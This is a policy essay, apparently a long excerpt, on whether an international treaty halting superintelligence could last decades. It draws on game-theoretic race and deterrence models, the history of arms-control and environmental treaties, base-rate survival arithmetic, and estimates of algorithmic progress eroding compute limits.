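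Most governments would probably fall somewhere between the two columns. Suppose that building superintelligence carries some chance of killing everyone and otherwise leads to the scores in the middle column. Racing against a rival that holds back is then worth 4 multiplied by the chance of survival, which is less than the 3 for mutual restraint once the risk of death exceeds 25%. Above that level, a state prefers to hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, but will race if it expects its rival to race. The higher a state believes the risk to be, the less it needs to trust its rival. At a risk of 30%, it would need to be about 88% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself made sense. At 90%, it would need to be only about 7% sure.

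Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also think an AI race is a coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it is also likely to provoke a war, produce a system nobody can control, or give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. But they show that a frightened state could still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build superintelligence, because that is the smaller risk. A treaty could reverse that decision by reducing the chance of China building it to below 10%.

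Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also revise their own scores. They cut the score for both states racing from 2 to 1 because a race is dangerous, and the score for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner's lead might not be decisive. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is a weak result, since a state with those scores does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races. Any doubt that the rival will hold back would therefore favour racing. Their argument works only if racing alone scores below 3, which it would if extinction is much worse than a rival's victory, as they suggest it might be.

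The main objection to Yudkowsky and Soares is that people disagree about the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the same 2023 survey of AI researchers as Scher and colleagues. About half or more of those surveyed put the risk of a disaster on this scale below 10%, well short of the 25% needed above. If specialists disagree this much, a treaty cannot depend on every government reaching the same view and keeping it.

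Roussel and colleagues include such beliefs in a model where each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which is safe but slower. If the two states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, a mutual pause is stable under their formulas when both states think losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. A state would keep pausing while its rival raced only if it thought losing control was at least 8.9 times as bad. When one state is clearly ahead, it may prefer to pause while the state behind cuts corners to overtake it.

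They argue that fear of losing control has been growing since 2023, and that a moratorium may therefore be closer to states' interests than people assume. They cite open letters, polls and new government safety institutes, which are signs of concern, but no major power has yet paused. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The pause in their model is also temporary, so a state that pauses can still win later, whereas a ban lasting generations would require states to give up more.

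### What happens if the treaty fails

Each state will compare the treaty with the race that would replace it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the standard model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, e, runs from 0, if they don't mind who succeeds, to 1, if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

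Suppose that nobody knows how capable any of the n teams is. A team that cuts its safety level, s, by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. If its enmity toward its rivals is e, winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But the cut also adds ε/n to its chance of causing a disaster. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss are equal, at s = µ/(en). If µ is 1 and enmity is at its maximum (e = 1), two teams end up with a 50% chance of disaster, and five with 80%. Two teams with half as much enmity take full precautions.

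More surprisingly, if the two bitter enemies know exactly how capable they both are, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader who knows a rival is close behind takes more risks. A treaty needs inspectors to show that each side is complying, but if they also reveal how close the two sides are, they could make a later race more dangerous. The model does not give either side the option to stop, so it describes the race a treaty would prevent but cannot show whether a treaty would last.

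### Why repetition might not help

Prisoner's dilemmas are common in trade and diplomacy, but people often cooperate in them because they expect to meet again. Suppose the two states play the game in the middle column every year, and each would respond to a single defection by racing for ever. A defector gets 4 instead of 3 this year, then 2 instead of 3 every year the game continues. If the chance of another round is always at least 50%, the expected losses are at least as large as the one-point gain, and cooperation can last.

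This reasoning assumes that the victim can retaliate. A state that controlled a superintelligence might be able to disarm its rival, and a state that lost control of one might leave nobody alive to respond. In either case, no one could punish the defector in a later round.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a single breakthrough would be decisive. To dominate a rival, a state might need AI many steps ahead of the rival's, and the rival could steal the model's weights, train its own model on the leader's outputs, or sabotage the leader's data centres. If they are right, defection would bring a few months' advantage and then retaliation, as in ordinary rivalries. They accept that self-improving AI might quickly create a large lead, but such rapid progress would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the resulting AI. Nobody knows how large a lead would be decisive, so a government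 might defect in the hope of winning outright even if the attempt would fail.

Repeated dealings between states probably help enforce the minor rules of a treaty better than the central one. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think an agreement could recover from a small violation that had not given the offender too large an advantage. The discovery of one secret data centre would make everybody wonder how many others there were, but the offender could rebuild trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a while. That is a real penalty for hiding some chips, but it is no use against a state that has already gained a decisive advantage by cheating.

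### When the risk of detection is enough

A state that would gain from a successful defection may still comply if its rival would probably find out in time to respond. Defection is a bad bet when:

chance of timely detection × loss if detected > chance of escape × gain from escape

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, gives illustrative payoffs for a state deciding whether to defect. In its main example, the state gets 2.5 if both sides comply, 3.2 if it defects without a response, 1.0 in an open race, and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while its rival advances. A state that defects undetected gains 0.7 compared with complying. If its rival finds out in time, it loses 1.5, because the rival restarts its own programme and the race begins. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected gain is 0.56 and the expected loss is 0.30, so defection is worthwhile. At 40%, the gain is 0.42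 and the loss is 0.60, so it isn't. The expected gain and loss are equal at about 32%.

A 32% chance of detection, which sounds easy to achieve, would deter only a government that calculates correctly. A government that misjudged the odds and cheated anyway would escape detection 68% of the time. That is tolerable in a fishing agreement, but perhaps not in a treaty that a single violation could end.

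Aarne and Petrie calculate how likely a defector must be to win the race that follows for defection to be worthwhile. They value mutual compliance at 1, victory at 1.5 and both defeat and catastrophe at 0, and assume a 10% chance that the race ends in catastrophe. Defection is then worthwhile only if the defector has more than a 74% chance of winning. If victory is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%. They acknowledge that real states would rather lose to other people than be killed by an AI. Counting defeat as less bad than extinction could make defection more tempting.

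### Why the time to respond can shrink

Gan's model explains how long a state has to respond, and why that time may shrink even while both sides comply. In the model, a follower starts six months behind a leader. The follower makes progress through its own research and diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the capability gap each month and provides 81% of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six.

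Suppose the leader and the follower agree to pause for 36 months while continuing safety research. If the follower secretly restarts at the beginning of the pause, the leader has 12 months to find out and restart too. These 12 months are the response window, the time a state has to act after a rival starts a forbidden AI advance and before it becomes decisive.

In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months while frontier AI stands still. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, but a follower that defects later in the pause still catches up sooner, because it starts from the same place with many more chips.

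This makes monitoring a greater burden. Gan models detection as random, with inspectors discovering an ongoing violation at some average monthly rate. To have a 32% chance of discovering it within 12 months, they need a rate of 0.032 a month, or one discovery every 31 months on average. To have the same chance in half the time, they need twice the rate. Monitoring lowers each state's payoff by 27 times the monthly rate.

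| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Discoveries needed per month | Value of complying, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

An open race gives each state a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both would rather race than fund the monitoring needed to deter defection. Each will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring, the difference between its payoffs from mutual compliance and from a race. That much monitoring produces 0.056 discoveries a month, which is enough to deter a defector only if the response window is at least 6.89 months. The window shrinks to that length at month 18.9, after which voluntary cooperation is no longer possible. Even at the start of the pause, with the full 1.5 spent on monitoring, a secret advance would have about a 51% chance of going undetected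 until it was too late to respond.

How long cooperation can last depends heavily on the agreement's terms and costs. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8. By then, so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a defector could overtake it. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation is impossible from the start. If the leader needs one month to restart after discovering a violation, it can rely on the agreement only until month 14.8.

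The states could also agree to match each other's safety research and verify that they had done so. This makes complying safer for both, which raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6 and lets cooperation last until month 25.5. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement can begin at the original monitoring cost.

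None of these dates is a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs to illustrate the argument and does not claim they measure what real governments want. The example also fixes the leader's opportunity to defect at 12 months, although growing compute could help a cheating leader too. It treats overtaking a paused rival as a victory, but in the model's simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first, so a government that knew this might see little point in defecting.

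The assumption that matters most for durable restraint is that compute keeps growing. If compute doubled every three months, cooperation would end at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. If a treaty froze compute, the response window would stay at 12 months or more, and with the other numbers unchanged the states could keep up the monitoring indefinitely. The model therefore supports limiting chips as well as training, but gives little reason to think that every treaty must soon fail. The freeze would have to cover secret stocks of chips, and even then better algorithms could shorten the window.

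The model also implies, uncomfortably for Yudkowsky and Soares, that a government sure superintelligence would kill everyone cannot plausibly threaten to build it in revenge. In Gan's example, if one side defects, the other punishes it by racing too. But in the takeoff simulation behind the example, a race at full speed carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. When Gan uses that risk in the game, the leader prefers to keep waiting even after it discovers a violation, so its threat to race is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone has no reason to build it, but it needs some way other than racing to stop a defector.

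### Threatening to sabotage a rival

One alternative is to threaten to wreck the defector's project, as states do in Barnett and Scher's Threat of Sabotage scenario. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals might begin with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues present this as a description of states' existing incentives, not a call for attacks. They think that deterrence, if managed carefully, could discourage dangerous projects without leading to war.

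This kind of deterrence does not require a treaty, but it could support one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it might gain useful time but doubt that it would be stable. If developers use AI to secure their systems against cyberattack, rivals may be able to threaten only missile strikes. A state might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a forbidden training run was under way there. Deterrence also depends on shared beliefs, since a government that sees nothing dangerous in its next training run may not expect an attack. Barnett and Scher add that governments are slow and may not develop the means of sabotage in time.

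The AI Futures Project's plan for a US–Chinese deal relies on a similar threat, since each country could destroy the other's compute but would lose its own. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear signal, because radar can detect incoming missiles. The signal that an AI project had become dangerous might be a judgment by experts, who often disagree. Either country could also use the threat for some other purpose. If China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States did, it might gain by destroying both countries' supplies. The Center for American Progress has proposed an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, which could help clear up a false alarm but would do little against a deliberate attack.

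The threat of sabotage is more credible against a weak state than a strong one. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the United States, China, Russia and other powers jointly warning that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. Such an alliance could probably intimidate a small country with one large data centre. The precedent is much less useful if the defector is the United States or China, because either could answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

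Sabotage is also unlikely to keep working for generations. Better algorithms and distributed training could eventually let developers do without large data centres, which are the easiest targets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect deterrence to slow AI progress rather than halt it permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

### New leaders and new powers

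Most of these calculations cover a single decision or a few years. Over several generations, both the people making the decisions and the states they lead will change.

A new leader may judge the danger differently. With the scores in the first table, a leader who puts the risk of death at 30% and fully trusts the other side will comply. A successor who puts it at 20% has a reason to defect, even if neither the technology nor the rival's behaviour has changed. If both countries changed leaders every eight years, the treaty would have to survive about 25 changes of leader in a century. Roussel and colleagues also note that governments do not always pursue a single aim. An American president facing an election every four years may choose a policy that helps to win it but harms the country later.

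Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be stable under fewer conditions as more states become able to build superintelligence, because Armstrong and colleagues found that extra competitors usually make a race more dangerous. Each new state makes its own estimate of the risk, and the most optimistic state may be the one that defects. But if the new states also fear superintelligence, they can help watch for defectors and punish them. A larger treaty could therefore be stronger or weaker, depending mainly on how much its members agree about the danger.

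A shift in relative strength can break a treaty even if no one's opinions change. In Aarne and Petrie's example, a state with an even chance of winning a race values racing at 0.675 and complying at 1. If its chance rises to 80%, racing is worth 1.08, and the state would do better to leave the treaty. A rising power may also endanger the treaty earlier, as it draws level, because in Gan's model a follower that catches up in compute leaves its rival less time to respond.

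Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions to make the treaty worth more to the stronger one. In response to the critique's doubt that a rising China would see any need for the deal, the AI Futures Project says that the United States would have more reason to want one if China caught up. That would help only if the two countries could agree on new terms before the stronger one left, and the project's plan has no procedure for settling such disputes. The plan's defenders reply that governments could handle them case by case. That might work for a few years, but over a century the parties would have to renegotiate many times, often just when one of them had the most to gain by refusing.

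## How long arms and environmental treaties have lasted

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, spent more than fifty years trying to maintain arms treaties while their leaders, weapons and relative strength changed. Their last treaty limiting nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026. Several treaties with far more members are still in force, including some that members have broken. The ages below are as of December 2026.

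| Regime | What it restricts | Years in force | Members | Serious cheating | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Military bases and nuclear tests in Antarctica | 65 | Nearly 60 | None known | Standing |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Spread of nuclear weapons | 56 | About 190 | Iraq, Libya, North Korea | Standing |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Making or keeping biological weapons | 51 | Nearly 190 | Soviet Union | Standing |
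| Montreal Protocol | Chemicals that destroy ozone | 37 | Every country | Factories in China | Standing |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Making, keeping or using chemical weapons | 29 | 193 | Syria | Standing |
| INF Treaty | Ground-launched missiles of medium range | 31 | The two superpowers | Russia, according to the US | US withdrew, 2019 |
| ABM Treaty | Defences against long-range missiles | Almost 30 | The two superpowers | Soviet Union | US withdrew, 2002 |
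| START treaties | Long-range nuclear weapons | 30, with a gap | The two superpowers | No large breach of the limits known | Expired, 2026 |

### How the superpower treaties ended

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each side to defend only two sites, later one, against long-range missiles, on the reasoning that a country that could not block a counterattack would be less tempted to strike first. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials claimed for years that it tracked spacecraft, then admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle it. The treaty survived this violation but ended after the stronger side's aims changed. By 2001 the United States wanted defences against countries such as North Korea, and President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice. The treaty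 ended in 2002, after almost thirty years in force.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and inspections of each side's sites continued until 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was building large numbers of similar missiles. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

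The first START treaty took nine years of intermittent talks, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. START expired in 2009, and fourteen months passed before New START replaced it. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It allowed only one extension of up to five years, which the two presidents used in 2021. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation because of the war in Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits.

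No binding agreement has replaced New START. Russia offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti (2026). The newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports that the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Those six months ended in August, and talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September, according to DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

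On 19 November the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin said their statement would not force countries to comply. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the statement contained no steps towards limits. Earlier dialogues ended because of disputes over other issues. The United States ended one with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and China dropped another after a single meeting because the United States was arming Taiwan. The same disputes could end a treaty on AI, even if both sides still feared superintelligence.

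### The treaties that still stand

Members of the Antarctic Treaty have had little trouble keeping their promise not to build military bases in Antarctica, because no country needs to defend it. Giving up its minerals was harder, but in 1991 the members banned mining there with no end date. After 2048 they can call a conference to review the ban.

The NPT originally had a term of 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely without a vote, after the nuclear powers promised to negotiate a test ban and pursue disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors also missed a secret Iraqi programme before the 1991 Gulf War, because they visited only the sites Iraq had declared. Still, there are nine nuclear powers today, while President Kennedy feared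 in 1963 that there might be as many as 25 in the 1970s. That is a good result for nuclear weapons, but a treaty on superintelligence would have failed if four countries built it anyway.

By 2023, the Chemical Weapons Convention's permanent inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes in all. Syria joined in 2013 but kept some of its weapons, and its air force used sarin in 2017. A member can demand a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to any suspicious site, but none did in the convention's first quarter-century. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025) borrows the idea of challenge inspections for an AI treaty.

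The Montreal Protocol has phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government cracked down. CFC-11 can be detected in the air, and a few years of illegal production would delay the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. An illegal AI project would leave no such trace, and it might need only a few undetected years to build superintelligence.

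### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and became one of its three official custodians. At about the same time, the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov was persuading Soviet leaders that genetic engineering, the technique Berg's group would soon ask scientists to pause, could produce weapons the West did not have. By 1974 the government had set up Biopreparat, which officially developed drugs and vaccines for civilians. It did make some, and this helped hide its weapons work because the same tanks can grow bacteria for either purpose.

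At its height Biopreparat employed about 30,000 people at dozens of sites. They bred strains of plague and anthrax that resisted antibiotics, and they worked on smallpox and Marburg virus. Engineers designed a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, to make about 300 tonnes of anthrax in wartime. Most employees knew only their own part of the work. Many believed the Americans were doing the same, because their superiors told them that President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 had been a trick.

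In April 1979 anthrax escaped from an army laboratory in Sverdlovsk that was part of the same weapons effort, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government said in 1980 that it suspected a leak from the laboratory, but it had no right to inspect the site. Some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and the weapons programme continued to grow.

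Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme when he defected to Britain in October 1989. Britain and the United States protested in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts hid evidence and avoided questions. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and gave a much fuller account. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed and ordered it to end. Foreign inspectors never got into the main military laboratories, and in recent years the American government has said that Russia still has an offensive programme.

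The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale from the day it took effect in 1975, and outsiders had no proof for more than fourteen years. Its Biopreparat program shows that verification can fail, although *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* lists biological weapons treaties among the precedents for verifying compliance. It also shows that tens of thousands of people can keep a secret, at least in a closed society that punishes talking. A secret AI project would need far fewer people, but it would also need chips and electricity, which are harder to hide than fermenters.

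The Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention from the start, so the treaty's age is a poor measure of how well it has worked. Measured only up to its first serious breach, its lifespan would be zero. The world avoided the worst consequences because the Soviet Union never used these weapons in a war.

### What the lasting treaties have in common

Inspection does not explain which treaties are still in force. The INF and START treaties had some of the most intrusive inspections ever agreed and are no longer in force, while the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, still is. Inspection affects whether members obey a treaty more than whether they still want it. Friedman makes this point about the AI Futures Project's plan in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that monitoring can reveal a violation but gives a state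 no reason to stay in a treaty once technology, leadership and relative power have changed. That is roughly what happened with the ABM Treaty, whose one famous violation had been corrected before the United States withdrew.

Withdrawal rules also explain little about how long treaties have lasted. The NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention are still in force, although members can leave with three months' notice, half of what the ABM and INF treaties required. Expiry dates matter somewhat more. New START ended because its text ruled out another extension, and keeping its limits would have required a new agreement when the United States and Russia were barely talking. But the ABM and INF treaties ended without having expiry dates, and the NPT's members removed its expiry date.

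How long a treaty lasts seems to depend more on how many members it has and the value of what they gave up. A treaty between two countries ends if either leaves, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty survived North Korea's departure. An AI treaty with 190 members could still be as fragile as a treaty between two if it depended on two of them. In Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, the United States and China are the first members of the governing council, and the other countries could hardly keep the agreement going if either left.

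Most of the lasting treaties also forbid things that their members could do without. Nixon gave up biological weapons partly because the United States already had nuclear ones. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, a market that Scher puts at about $10 billion when countries agreed the Montreal Protocol. Scher compares this with Nvidia's more recent stock market value of $4 trillion, which exaggerates the difference because one figure is the size of a market and the other is the price of a company. Scher's own rough guess is that the AI industry is about thirty times larger, so governments would still have much more to give up.

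*The Manhattan Trap* adds that verification has tended to succeed when inspectors could distinguish the banned activity from civilian work and when that activity was not integrated into the economy. AI meets neither condition well. However, Scher notes one advantage that none of the eight treaties had, which is that superintelligence is dangerous to its own builder. This helps only if governments believe in the danger.

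This evidence comes from only eight treaties, and the three that ended were alike in almost every way. Each had two rivals as its main members and covered weapons that both wanted. We therefore cannot tell from the historical record which of these features caused the treaties to end.

### The arithmetic of duration

If a regime has the same chance, p, of breaking down each year, its chance of lasting n years is (1 − p)ⁿ.

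| Yearly chance of breakdown | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 30 years | Lasts 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 3.3% | 71% | 37% | 3% |
| 6.7% | 50% | 12% | 0.1% |

For a 90% chance of lasting a century, the yearly risk has to be about 0.1%.

The eight regimes have been in force for about 330 years in total, and three have ended, a rate of roughly 0.9% a year. That rate is probably too low, because people are more likely to remember treaties that mattered for a long time. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, ended in 1936 after Japan gave notice, and START II never took effect. The three superpower regimes alone ended at a rate of about 3.3% a year.

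The other five treaties have together lasted about 240 years without any of them ending. If their true risk of ending were 1.2% a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of a record that clean. Ruling out a yearly risk above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 treaty-years without a failure. A treaty needs a yearly risk of about 0.1% or less to have a 90% chance of lasting a century, so the record is too short to justify promising those odds for an AI treaty.

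The AI Futures Project is much more pessimistic than the treaty record would suggest. Its *Plan A*, a list of questions for further research, describes a full shutdown, or "Plan S", as an indefinite halt to all progress in frontier AI, intended to last at least a few years. In "AI 2040" the project says that even a well-implemented shutdown would plausibly collapse "within a decade or so". If "plausibly" means a 50% chance within ten years, the constant yearly risk is 6.7% and the shutdown has a 12% chance of lasting thirty years. If it means a 20% chance, the yearly risk is about 2.2%, and the shutdown has a 51% chance of lasting thirty years and an 11% chance of lasting a hundred. The discussion under *AI 2040 Plan A* mentions a version of the shutdown meant to gain more than 25 years, which would have an 18% chance of lasting that long at a yearly risk of 6.7%.

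Friedman reports that the project gives its preferred slowdown deal a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. In a comment on thezvi's post, someone who appears to have co-written the scenario puts that risk at about 50% by 2040, and the risk that a secret project would build AI better than top human experts without being detected at only about 10%. These estimates make an open breakdown more likely than another secret program like Biopreparat. The end of all three superpower regimes supports that ranking, but 10% seems optimistic because the best-known case of large-scale cheating went unproved for fourteen years.

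A yearly risk of 6.7% is twice the rate at which the superpower regimes ended. The project could defend it by arguing that governments would be giving up far more than missile defences. But if an AI treaty were as likely to end each year as those regimes were, it would have a 71% chance of surviving its first decade, so the historical record alone does not give reason to expect collapse within ten years. The project says that someone should study the base rates more seriously, and how an AI deal would differ from past agreements.

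### Is the yearly risk constant?

Regimes may become less likely to fail as they age, because officials build careers on them and companies stop lobbying for a product they no longer make. If the yearly risk of failure began at 6.7% and halved every ten years, the chance of lasting a century would be about 36%, compared with 0.1% if the risk stayed constant.

Accounting for uncertainty about a treaty's strength also raises its estimated chance of lasting. Suppose a treaty is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 0.1% yearly risk of collapse, or fragile, with a 6.7% risk. Its chance of lasting a century is 45%, because a sturdy treaty has a 90% chance of lasting that long and a fragile one has almost none. Using the average yearly risk of 3.4% would wrongly give 3%. If the treaty reached its thirtieth year, people could be 89% confident that it was the sturdy kind. Someone who is pessimistic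 about a treaty's first decade can therefore still be optimistic about it if it survives that long.

The three superpower treaty regimes fit this view poorly. All ended about thirty years after they began, which looks more like weakening with age than entrenchment, although three cases could easily bunch together by chance. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives reasons to expect the same with AI, since presidents will change and popular support for a pause may fade. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the scenario, is more hopeful and passes on a suggestion that powerful AI systems could enforce promises that a rising state would otherwise break. Under a full shutdown, only the AI that existed when it began would be available to do this.

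Governments can also rebuild a regime after it fails, which the simple arithmetic leaves out. The fourteen months between START I and New START did little harm, because neither side could have gained a decisive advantage in that time. Ordinary arms control can tolerate such gaps. If a regime broke down once a century on average and took five years to replace, it would be in force about 95% of the time.

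The danger of a gap in an AI treaty depends on what people could build during it. Suppose the treaty has a 6.7% chance of breaking down each year, but governments restore it quickly enough that each breakdown carries only a 20% chance of somebody building superintelligence. The yearly risk of superintelligence being built drops to about 1.3%, and the chance of getting through a century without it rises to about 26%. If each breakdown carried a 90% chance instead, restoring the treaty would hardly help.

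Speed would therefore matter a lot, but arms negotiations are slow. The Kremlin's spokesman, quoted by DeCamp, expects any successor to New START to need "very lengthy, meticulous, and expert-level negotiations". Friedman recommends beginning with narrow obligations and limited inspections, and adding withdrawal periods and national laws that can survive a change of leader. National laws could be especially useful in a gap between treaties. If the United States and China had each banned work on superintelligence at home, the end of the treaty would not by itself make that work legal, and diplomats would have until one of the legislatures repealed its ban to negotiate a replacement.

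## Why a fixed limit on AI weakens with time

A treaty can protect people less each year even if every member obeys it for decades. Most proposals for restraint rely on limiting training compute. Scher and colleagues would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what they estimate DeepSeek-R1 used, and would require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. Such a limit caps capability only as long as training methods don't improve. Once researchers can get the same result with a third of the operations, a developer training at the limit can build a system that used to take three times as much compute.

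### How quickly methods improve

The name "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading because some of the progress comes from better training data, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. The usual figure of threefold a year comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others. According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), that paper's data end in 2023 and mainly concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks such as writing code.

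Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold a year. They used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability, and assumed that a model's capability (C) depends on its training compute (F) as follows:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family used a single set of methods. On average, k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. This figure is uncertain because k varied widely between the three families, and the resulting estimates range from no progress to fiftyfold a year.

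MIRI's own figure is higher still. For each level of capability, its researcher found the least compute anyone had used to reach it and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. One way of averaging gives sixteenfold a year, and another about sixtyfold. A critic in the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the rates for individual levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold, a bad sign for the method. The critic also objected that developers increasingly tune models to the tests, but agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress.

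MIRI measured catch-up, meaning how cheaply people can match something that already exists. Catch-up is probably faster than progress at the frontier, partly because developers can use a strong model's output to train a smaller one, and partly because they know the goal is achievable. If governments imposed a ban after somebody had built a dangerous system, the catch-up rate would be the relevant one. If they acted earlier, there would be no dangerous system to copy, and the slower rates of frontier progress would be a better guide.

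Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier. A Chinese account of the statement, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run ever exceeding that figure. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI start to apply at the same figure. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. That tenfold cut would offset about two years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year, or fifteen months at sixfold.

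In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for treaties that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models need not include the largest. Nesov guesses that one of the strongest, Fable 5, took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that this year's methods would reduce that to 10²⁶. If so, training such a model would still take a hundred times more compute than Scher and colleagues' limit allows. Better methods would close that gap in about four years if they cut the compute needed threefold each year, and in about two and a half years if they cut it sixfold.

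### The arithmetic over ten and thirty years

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁴ operations today. The table shows how many it would take later if past rates of progress continued.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10⁹ |
| Sixfold | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 5 |

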